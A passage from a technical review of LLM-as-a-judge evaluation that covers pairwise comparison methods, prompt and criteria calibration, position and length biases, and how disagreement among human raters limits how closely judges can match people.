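PairS ranks texts but doesn't grade them. Quantile matching can turn the ranking into grades, but the designer has to know or guess how human grades are distributed, because comparisons alone can't show that every text in a collection is poor.

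### How close PairS came to human rankings

The table shows rank correlations between human coherence scores and the judgments of GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge in the 2024 experiments. News Room contains 60 articles with seven summaries each.

| Collection | Direct scoring | Scoring weighted by probability | PairS-beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Room | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| SummEval | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
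| HANNA | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Weighting each grade by its probability produces fine-grained scores with few ties, but it improved the correlations much less than PairS did, so breaking ties probably doesn't explain most of PairS's gain.

All three correlations are still far from 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two rankings have in common, so on SummEval that share rose from roughly 19% to 28%. Some of the remaining gap comes from disagreement among the human raters.

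Comparisons didn't always help. For the consistency of SummEval summaries, PairS-beam lowered GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.49 to 0.45 and Mistral's from 0.37 to 0.30. People gave most of those summaries the top score, so the judge often had to choose between summaries they had rated equally. On HANNA, Llama 2's correlation for complexity fell from 0.33 to 0.17.

Averaging over both orders of each pair improved the results further. Liu and colleagues tested this with PairS-greedy on coherence, using Mistral, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4 Turbo. The correlation rose for every model on every collection, by between 0.002 and 0.073. The largest gain was Mistral's on SummEval, from 0.256 to 0.329.

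### Comparisons with a newer judge

In 2026, Landesberg tested comparisons using GPT-5 as the judge on 7,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5 either scored each answer separately from 0 to 100 or saw both and replied A, B or TIE. In the table, a choice is correct if it matches the reference scores, and the possible gain is how much a perfect judge would improve on a random choice.

| Measure | Separate scores | Comparisons |
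|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct choices, excluding ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct choices, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally. In 3,662 of those pairs, one answer had a higher reference score. When GPT-5 saw both answers together, it nearly always chose one and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect differences that its equal scores didn't reflect.

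A designer should expect less than 61.2% when the answers are similar in quality. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and the judge almost always got these right. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing the best of several. But both methods were tested on the same pairs, so these factors don't explain why comparisons did better.

When the task was to choose the best of four answers, comparing them in pairs did worse than scoring each one separately. On 40 questions, GPT-5 captured 68.6% of the possible gain when it compared all six pairs and 79.8% when it scored the answers separately, which used about half as many tokens. GPT-4.1 mini, tested on 100 questions, captured 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores.

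These samples are small, and GPT-5's scores captured only 21.0% of the possible gain in the main best-of-four test, which covered 5,000 questions. The large difference suggests that the smaller test used easier answers or different reference scores. These results are evidence that the benefit of comparisons depends on the task, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

The reference scores may not be human either. They appear to come from the project described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reports that GPT-5 produced the reference labels in a public sample from that project. If GPT-5 also produced the labels for the 7,000 pairs, Landesberg's test shows that GPT-5's comparisons agree with its own scores, which is little evidence that they agree with people.

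Sood argues that judges are better at ordering answers than at measuring their quality. In the public sample, GPT-4.1 nano gave 61% of answers the same score. When it scored two answers to the same question differently, it ordered them correctly in 22 of 26 cases. But 18 of those pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer, and it ordered all of them correctly. It ordered only four of the other eight correctly, which is no better than guessing.

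### When comparisons strengthen a bias

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that comparisons can amplify a judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers or an authoritative tone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by adding distracting features to answers, which reversed about 35% of the judge's pairwise preferences but only 9% of its absolute scores.

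This fits Landesberg's result. If two answers are almost equally good, a judge that scores them separately will often give both the same grade. A judge that compares them has to find a difference, which may be in quality or just in how confident they sound. Comparisons therefore reveal weak preferences of both kinds. Coarse scales may also explain part of the contrast between 35% and 9%, because a distraction can influence a judge without changing its grade.

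Comparisons may be more stable, since in JudgeSense rewording the prompt changed choices less often than it changed five-point ratings. But a choice that stays the same when the prompt is reworded and the answer orders are averaged can still depend on the length or tone of the answers.

### Combining order correction with human comparisons

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats position bias and disagreement with people as separate problems. Its method ranks whole chatbots, not single texts, and combines many comparisons by LLM judges with a smaller number by people.

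DIAL first estimates each judge's position bias with a model like the one that Xu and colleagues use for length bias:

log-odds that the judge prefers i to j = s_i − s_j + a × b

Here s is the judge's underlying score for a chatbot, and b is the judge's preference for the answer shown first. a is 1 if i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. Because each pair can appear in both orders, the judge's comparisons alone are enough to estimate b.

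Averaging the probabilities from the two orders is less exact. Suppose s_i − s_j = 1 and b = 1. The judge prefers i with probability 88% when i comes first and 50% when it comes second, for an average of 69%. Without position bias, the probability would be 73%. Averaging removes the advantage of either position but makes the preference look weaker than it is.

Next, DIAL combines the corrected scores of all the judges into a consensus and fits it to the human comparisons. In the anchored version, the human data only stretch or shrink the differences between chatbots, so the consensus ranking stays the same unless people clearly reverse it. In the adaptive version, the human comparisons can change the consensus itself. This version sets the weight of the LLM judges by estimating how well each weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

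Using the consensus reduces the number of human comparisons needed because it leaves less to estimate. With 20 chatbots, a method that uses only human comparisons has to estimate 19 differences in quality, while the anchored version estimates one number. If human preferences differ from the consensus only in scale, Cai and colleagues' theory predicts that the anchored version will have about one-nineteenth the expected excess prediction error of the human-only method for the same number of human comparisons. If people and judges rank the chatbots differently, the anchored version has an error that more human data can't remove.

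Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on the benchmarks Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, using more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. On Chatbot Arena, DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human rankings even when it had few human comparisons. Fitting a ranking to the human comparisons alone became reliably possible only at 800 comparisons. With fewer, the estimated scores could become infinite, for example when a chatbot won every comparison in the sample.

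With 800 or more human comparisons, a simpler method, isotonic calibration of the judges' consensus, came within 0.013 of adaptive DIAL on Kendall's τ. DIAL's advantage is therefore clearest when human comparisons are scarce. Its order correction removes the effect of the answers' position in the prompt, but not the effect of rewording the instructions.

### Drafting criteria from human scores

Comparisons change the format of the question, but a designer can also keep the 1-to-5 scale and explain it better. AutoCalibrate, the method that Liu, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses expert scores to write the explanation:

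1. Show GPT-4 a few texts with expert scores and ask it to infer the scoring criteria. Repeat this with different texts to get a range of drafts.
2. Have GPT-4 score a labelled set of texts under each draft, and keep the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts'.
3. Show GPT-4 texts that it scored very differently from the experts, and ask it to revise the criteria.
4. Test the revised drafts alongside the earlier ones and choose the best.

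On News Room, the average rank correlation over four criteria was 0.578 with no written criteria, 0.614 with drafted and selected criteria, and 0.638 after revision. On SummEval, the full method raised this average from 0.493 to 0.529.

The starting prompt didn't define the criteria, so some of this gain comes from having a definition at all, which a person could also write. G-Eval, an earlier GPT-4 method whose prompt already defines the criteria, reached 0.514 on SummEval. It averages 20 scores per text, while AutoCalibrate needs only one call once the criteria are ready.

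Revising the criteria can give the judge a standard that adjusting its scores cannot. After seeing its errors on fluency, GPT-4 added that a summary should have the right format and not be a list of bullet points, and the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.64. The revised criteria also reflect one panel's preferences, so a different panel might disagree with them. Because the method picks the best of many drafts, the designer should check the chosen draft on labelled texts that were not used to select it.

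### Searching for balanced wording

ZEPO, from Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, chooses a prompt for pairwise comparisons without any human labels. When the pairs are in random order, an unbiased judge should choose each letter about half the time. ZEPO looks for the wording that comes closest to this:

fairness = −|share of pairs where the judge chooses A − 0.5|

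A score of 0 is best. In each of five rounds, GPT-3.5 writes five paraphrases of the current instruction, the judge applies each one to the same unlabelled pairs, and ZEPO keeps the wording with the highest fairness. On SummEval, ZEPO uses 2,400 comparisons per wording, enough to show the judge every pair of summaries for each of ten articles in both orders.

With the original fluency instruction, the judge chose the same letter about 92% of the time, a fairness of −0.417. With the selected instruction, it did so about 52% of the time, a fairness of −0.018. The selected instruction mostly replaced words with near-synonyms. For example, it asked about the "smoothness" of each summary.

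For the small models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the rank correlation across wordings between balance and the judge's agreement with human raters was 0.95, probably because the worst wordings made the judge choose one letter almost regardless of the texts. But a balanced prompt isn't necessarily a good one, since a judge that tossed a coin would also have a fairness near 0.

The table averages correlations with human scores over eight criteria from News Room and SummEval.

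| Judge | Direct scoring | Comparisons, original prompt | Comparisons, ZEPO prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

With the original prompt, Mistral's comparisons were less accurate than its scores, so the choice of wording decided whether comparisons helped at all.

Some of ZEPO's gain probably reflects a poor starting prompt. ZEPO uses PairS to turn comparisons into rankings, and the earlier PairS experiments included the same version of Mistral and the same eight criteria. Without any prompt optimization, Mistral averaged about 0.37 in those experiments with greedy search and 0.39 with beam search, both higher than the 0.35 it reached with ZEPO. The search settings may have differed between the two studies, but the original PairS instructions were apparently at least as good as the ones ZEPO found.

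### Whether a better prompt removes prompt sensitivity

AutoCalibrate and ZEPO both select a favourable prompt, but the judge remains sensitive to wording. Zhou and colleagues averaged Llama 3 8B's judgements over both orders of each pair, which brought its choices to within about one percentage point of an even split under every wording. Its correlation with human coherence scores still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 across instructions with the same meaning.

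Combining order averaging with prompt selection can work better than using either alone. On News Room, Llama 3's average correlation was 0.48 with the original prompt, 0.56 with ZEPO, 0.61 with order averaging and 0.64 with both. Order averaging alone helped more than ZEPO and needs no search, although it doubles the computation for every later comparison.

Selecting prompts could reduce sensitivity in a limited sense. If every designer ran ZEPO first, none would keep a prompt that made the judge choose the same letter 92% of the time, so their results would probably vary less. But two designers could still end up with different prompts, and the judge could give different verdicts under each, even if it agreed with people equally well under both.

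Suppose two prompts each produce scores that correlate at 0.64 with human scores, about the level that AutoCalibrate reached on News Room. The lowest possible correlation between the two sets of scores is:

0.64² − (1 − 0.64²) = −0.18

The two prompts could therefore produce unrelated scores while agreeing with people equally well. In practice, the same model produces both sets of scores, so they would probably share many errors and be much closer than this limit. A designer can measure how close by running the prompt search twice from different starting instructions, counting the verdicts that differ between the two selected prompts, and subtracting the number that change when one prompt is repeated.

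## How disagreement among people limits what a judge can match

Calibration is meant to bring a judge's scores closer to people's, but people often score the same text differently. No single score can match them all, so a designer has to decide what counts as agreement with a panel of raters.

### Three possible targets

Suppose three people rate a summary's coherence 1, 3 and 5. If the goal is to match the average rating, the judge should answer 3.

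A designer might want the judge to agree with a rater as closely as another rater does. If three raters score an answer 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, their scores differ from each other by 2, 2 and 4 points, or 2.67 on average. Any score from 1 to 5 differs from the raters' scores by at most 2 points on average, so the judge would pass this test whatever score it gave.

Matching the spread of ratings requires something else again, a probability of one-third each for 1, 3 and 5.

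| Judge's answer | Distance from the average rating | Average distance from one rater | Same spread as the raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 1.33 | No |
| Always 5 | 2 | 2.00 | No |
| 1, 3 or 5 at random | 1.33 | 1.78 | Yes |

When people's ratings of a text average 3, a judge that reproduces the spread of those ratings is further from the average on a typical run than one that always answers 3. Whether a judge should match the average or the spread depends on its purpose. Comparing two chatbots requires accurate averages, while finding the texts that people disagree about requires the spread. The score maps described earlier return one number per text, so they can't show disagreement.

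### Judges compared with individual raters

Mukherjee and colleagues tested 42 judges on two benchmarks in Indian languages. The judges were 15 existing models and 27 versions with extra training or examples in the prompt. One benchmark has 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Three people rated each answer. Only five judges scored these answers, so the comparison with individual raters is limited to those five.

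| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people | Judge–person agreement as a share of inter-human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

The first three columns of figures are average correlations. On the first two criteria, which the study classes as subjective, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that their ratings are right.

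Task quality, which asks whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can check, is the study's only objective criterion, so something else about it could explain the better result. The classification is also debatable, because whether an answer contains false claims is a factual question too. The judges had to answer that question from general knowledge, without looking anything up, so the results may depend on whether the judge has the means to check.

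The other benchmark covers health advice in three languages. The 14 existing models that scored it had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings and 0.18 with one another. Its data don't separate individual raters, so nobody can tell how well a person would have matched the human ratings.

### Why an average of raters flatters the judge

Averaging cancels some of the raters' individual quirks and mistakes, so the average is easier to predict than one person's score. On task quality, the judges' correlation was 0.418 with a single rater and 0.519 with the average of all three. Two raters correlated with each other at 0.474, so comparing the judges with the average makes them look better than people, although they were slightly worse at matching a single rater.

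If the raters are equally reliable, a standard formula gives the size of the advantage:

r(judge, average of k raters) = r(judge, one rater) × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r(two raters)))

With three raters who correlate at 0.474, the square root is 1.24, and 0.418 × 1.24 is 0.519. The multiplier doesn't depend on the judge, so it raises a poor judge's correlation by the same proportion as a good judge's.

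The advantage is larger with bigger panels. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the same 140 samples of second-language speech. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average, but a typical rater correlated at about 0.6 with the average of all 80.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts to the correlations between pairs of experts, and finds that the judge did substantially better. The comparison is uneven, because some, and perhaps all, of the judge's lead comes from averaging the experts.

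Holding out one rater at a time allows a fair comparison between the judge and human raters. The researcher sets one person's ratings aside, averages the others, and measures how well both the judge and the held-out person match that average. The researcher repeats this for each rater, then averages the held-out raters' results to get a human baseline.

In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, the judges' scores for task quality had a correlation of about 0.49 with the average of two human raters, compared with 0.55 for the held-out rater. The correlations were 0.25 and 0.43 for linguistic acceptability, and 0.29 and 0.44 for hallucinations. The best single judge slightly beat the held-out rater on task quality, but no judge matched that rater on the other two criteria.

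Newer models haven't clearly closed the gap. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used held-out raters on three software-engineering benchmarks, which cover code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. On all three, the best judge from the original study agreed with the panel less than a held-out person did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges.

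Judges can still seem to beat people on the items that people disagree about most, because of how those items are selected. If a researcher picks the summary rated 1, 3 and 5 because its raters disagreed, each rater is bound to agree poorly with the others. The judge's score plays no part in the selection, so the judge isn't put at the same disadvantage.

He and colleagues checked for this effect by putting a human rater in the judge's place. They used the other raters' scores to select contested items, then compared the held-out rater with those raters. On contested code summaries, the held-out rater showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo in judging whether a summary covers the code's content, so the model's lead there is not evidence of better judgement.

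*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns the held-out comparison into a decision rule. It leaves out one annotator at a time and estimates how often the judge represents the remaining annotators better than that person does. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, with an allowance for its lower cost.

That test needs the same annotators to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing a few human ratings for each item, replacing one with the judge's, and checking that agreement within the panel doesn't fall meaningfully. About 100 items are often enough. Passing either test supports replacing one annotator, but not a whole panel, because several copies of one judge would share its errors.

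### Spread and direction

A judge's scores can differ from people's in spread (how far apart it places the texts) and in direction (which texts it places higher). Suppose people rate three texts 1, 3 and 5. If a judge gives them 2.8, 3 and 3.2, the direction matches perfectly but the spread is only a tenth of the human one, which rescaling can fix. If the judge gives them 3, 5 and 1, the spread is right but the direction is wrong, and no rescaling that preserves the judge's order can correct it.

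Mukherjee and colleagues express direction as an angle, where 0° means a perfect correlation and 90° means none. They trained three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on human ratings and preferences for health answers. Training increased the spread of the models' scores from 32% to 108% of the human spread, but only reduced the angle from 87.7° to 87.1°.

That angle probably understates the improvement. It measures the worst-matched combination of the four criteria, and its margin of error for a single judge is several degrees. Training raised the ordinary correlation between the scores and the human ratings slightly, from 0.08 to 0.13, but the two remained almost unrelated.

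The researchers also rescaled the scores of two of the trained judges, using a separate straight line for each criterion. A rising line can't change the correlation within a single criterion, but the table's figures can change because they pool four criteria with different lines.

| Human-rated answers used to fit the lines | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no rescaling) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
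| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

With fewer than about 40 answers, the result was so unstable that the 95% interval included zero. Even with 160 answers, Sarvam-M improved only a little and Gemma got slightly worse.

Including human-rated answers in the judge's prompt worked better. With three examples, a trained version of Sarvam-M reached 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5 without examples. The study attributes this to the combination of training and examples, but the untrained Sarvam-M also reached 0.184 with up to three examples. Training made a difference only on individual criteria. All four improved with training and examples together, but examples alone didn't improve completeness.

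Among the other models, examples alone raised the untrained Gemma 3's correlation with human ratings from 0.124 to 0.166, but Aya Expanse's only from 0.011 to 0.019. Even a correlation of 0.184 means that the judge's scores account for only about 3% of the variation in those ratings.

### When several ratings are defensible

Two raters who give different scores may not really disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, where a single rater could defend more than one answer for the same item. Most rating tasks hide this by making each person choose one answer.

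Suppose 35% of raters call a comment toxic and 65% call it not toxic. At least two explanations fit:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sure | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Some could go either way | 20% | 50% | 30% |

If the undecided raters in the second row choose at random, half of them say "toxic", and the total is again 35%. But 50% of all raters in that row consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, compared with 35% in the first row. A moderator who removes a comment when at least half of the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer would remove it only in the second case.

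Guerdan and colleagues prove that single answers can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers fit. The problem affects judges too, because they settle undecided cases in different ways. When a judge chose the negative answer about the fluency of a SummEval summary, the chance that it also accepted the positive one as reasonable ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

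A designer who picks a judge by its agreement with a single answer per item can therefore pick the wrong one. In the toxicity task, Mistral Small's decisions were the closest to people's, but it ranked second worst by the usual measure. Across 11 tasks and nine judges, the published version of the study found that the usual method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using all the answers raters considered reasonable.

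These figures are hypothetical. The collections contained only single answers from people, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers the raters would have accepted, under a range of assumptions.

They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was almost as good as having them for every item. For the summary rated 1, 3 and 5, this would show whether the three people hold different views or chose different scores from the same acceptable range.

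### When people and judges struggle with different texts

Designers might expect a judge to be least reliable on the texts that people find hardest to rate. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found only a weak relation between the texts that are hard for people and those that are hard for judges. They fitted the same statistical model separately to the human SummEval ratings and to the ratings of 17 small open judges:

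log(chance of score c + 1 / chance of score c) = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − threshold for c

The model predicts a score for each rater, summary and criterion. The study calls a summary hard on a criterion if its actual scores are far from the predictions, which happens when raters disagree for reasons other than some being generally stricter than others.

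The estimated quality of the summaries had a rank correlation of 0.37 between people and judges, while hardness on each criterion had a correlation of only 0.09. The human panel mixed experts with crowdworkers, and the two groups' ratings are almost unrelated, so Cong and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the experts and judges of at least 7 billion parameters. The correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

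The true relation is probably somewhat stronger, because a hardness score based on three people's ratings is noisy. But noise alone wouldn't produce the clear differences between criteria. A summary counts as hard here if its hardness score is above the group's own median. By that measure, 75% of summaries were hard for judges to rate for consistency, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for judges and 57% for people. Small models may have difficulty checking a summary against its article, while people may have more varied ideas of what makes a text coherent.

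Human disagreement is therefore a poor predictor of where a judge will do badly. Simple features such as text length and the number of digits only partly predict which summaries are easy for people but hard for judges. Given one such summary and one other, a prediction based on these features ranks them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Human consistency also matters because a correction needs a stable target. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three human annotators on 242 customer-service calls handled by AI. The annotators' average scores were close on measures such as whether the agent captured details like order numbers correctly, but much further apart on how many turns the agent needed to recover from an error.

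In one set of telecom calls, the three annotators counted averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 recovery turns, while GPT-4.1 counted about 0.2. Multiplying GPT-4.1's figure by 6 would match the first annotator, but matching the second would require multiplying it by 22. Singh and colleagues conclude that calibration is well supported only where annotators agree. Their conclusion is sensible, but they inferred it from average scores and didn't fit or test a correction.

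The study's largest gaps between judges and people were on safety, where the annotators were fairly consistent. One safety measure is the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that the agent took only after the customer confirmed them. In telecom calls, annotators put this share between 79% and 100%, while the judges put it at about 20%. The study describes the annotators as stricter on safety, but by its own definition a higher score means a safer agent, so they were more lenient than the judges. A correction could make the averages match, but it wouldn't show whether the judge or the annotator was right about any particular call.

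### How much of the gap is human noise

One objection is that judges already agree with people as well as they can, and that the remaining gap is just noise in the human ratings. Noise does set a limit. As *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains, no predictor's correlation with a rating can exceed the square root of that rating's reliability:

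highest possible r = √reliability

A single rater's reliability is roughly the correlation between two raters. In the Indian-language benchmark, this limits a judge's correlation with one person to about 0.60 on the two subjective criteria and 0.69 on task quality. The judges reached 0.21 and 0.24 on the subjective criteria and 0.42 on task quality. Disagreement among raters therefore accounts for about half of the gap between the judges' correlations and 1.

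Disagreement among people also makes some judges look worse than they are. In the HANNA story collection, ratings averaged over three people have a reliability of 0.28 to 0.56, which limits the highest correlation any judge can reach to between 0.53 and 0.75. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation of 0.44 for coherence is much closer to that limit than to 1.

But noise in human ratings can't explain why judges do worse than held-out people, because both are scored against the same ratings. It can't explain the low correlation that Tiwari found for LLaMA-3-8B either, because the nine raters' scores in that study correlated with one another at 0.967, so their average contains almost no noise. It also doesn't affect prompt sensitivity, which researchers can measure without human ratings.

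Noise in the judges accounts for some of the remaining gap. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging the five judges' scores. On task quality, an average of two judges beat a held-out person. On linguistic acceptability, averaging all five raised the correlation with the two-rater average from 0.25 to 0.38, still below a single person's 0.43. They estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise it above about 0.40, although the human ratings are reliable enough to allow 0.73. The judges therefore seem to differ from people in a shared way that averaging can't remove.

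Treating all human disagreement as noise also assumes that the raters are trying to measure the same thing. Narayanan estimated the reliability of the SummEval panels' average coherence ratings at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Even with that much noise, a judge could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with either panel, yet the Qwen2.5 judge's scores were almost unrelated to the crowdworkers'.

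A stronger judge didn't solve this. As the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts over the four criteria rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

The two panels seem to have rated different things. The system that wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, which depended more on the article being summarised. Even a judge that matched the crowdworkers perfectly would be almost useless for comparing summarisation systems.
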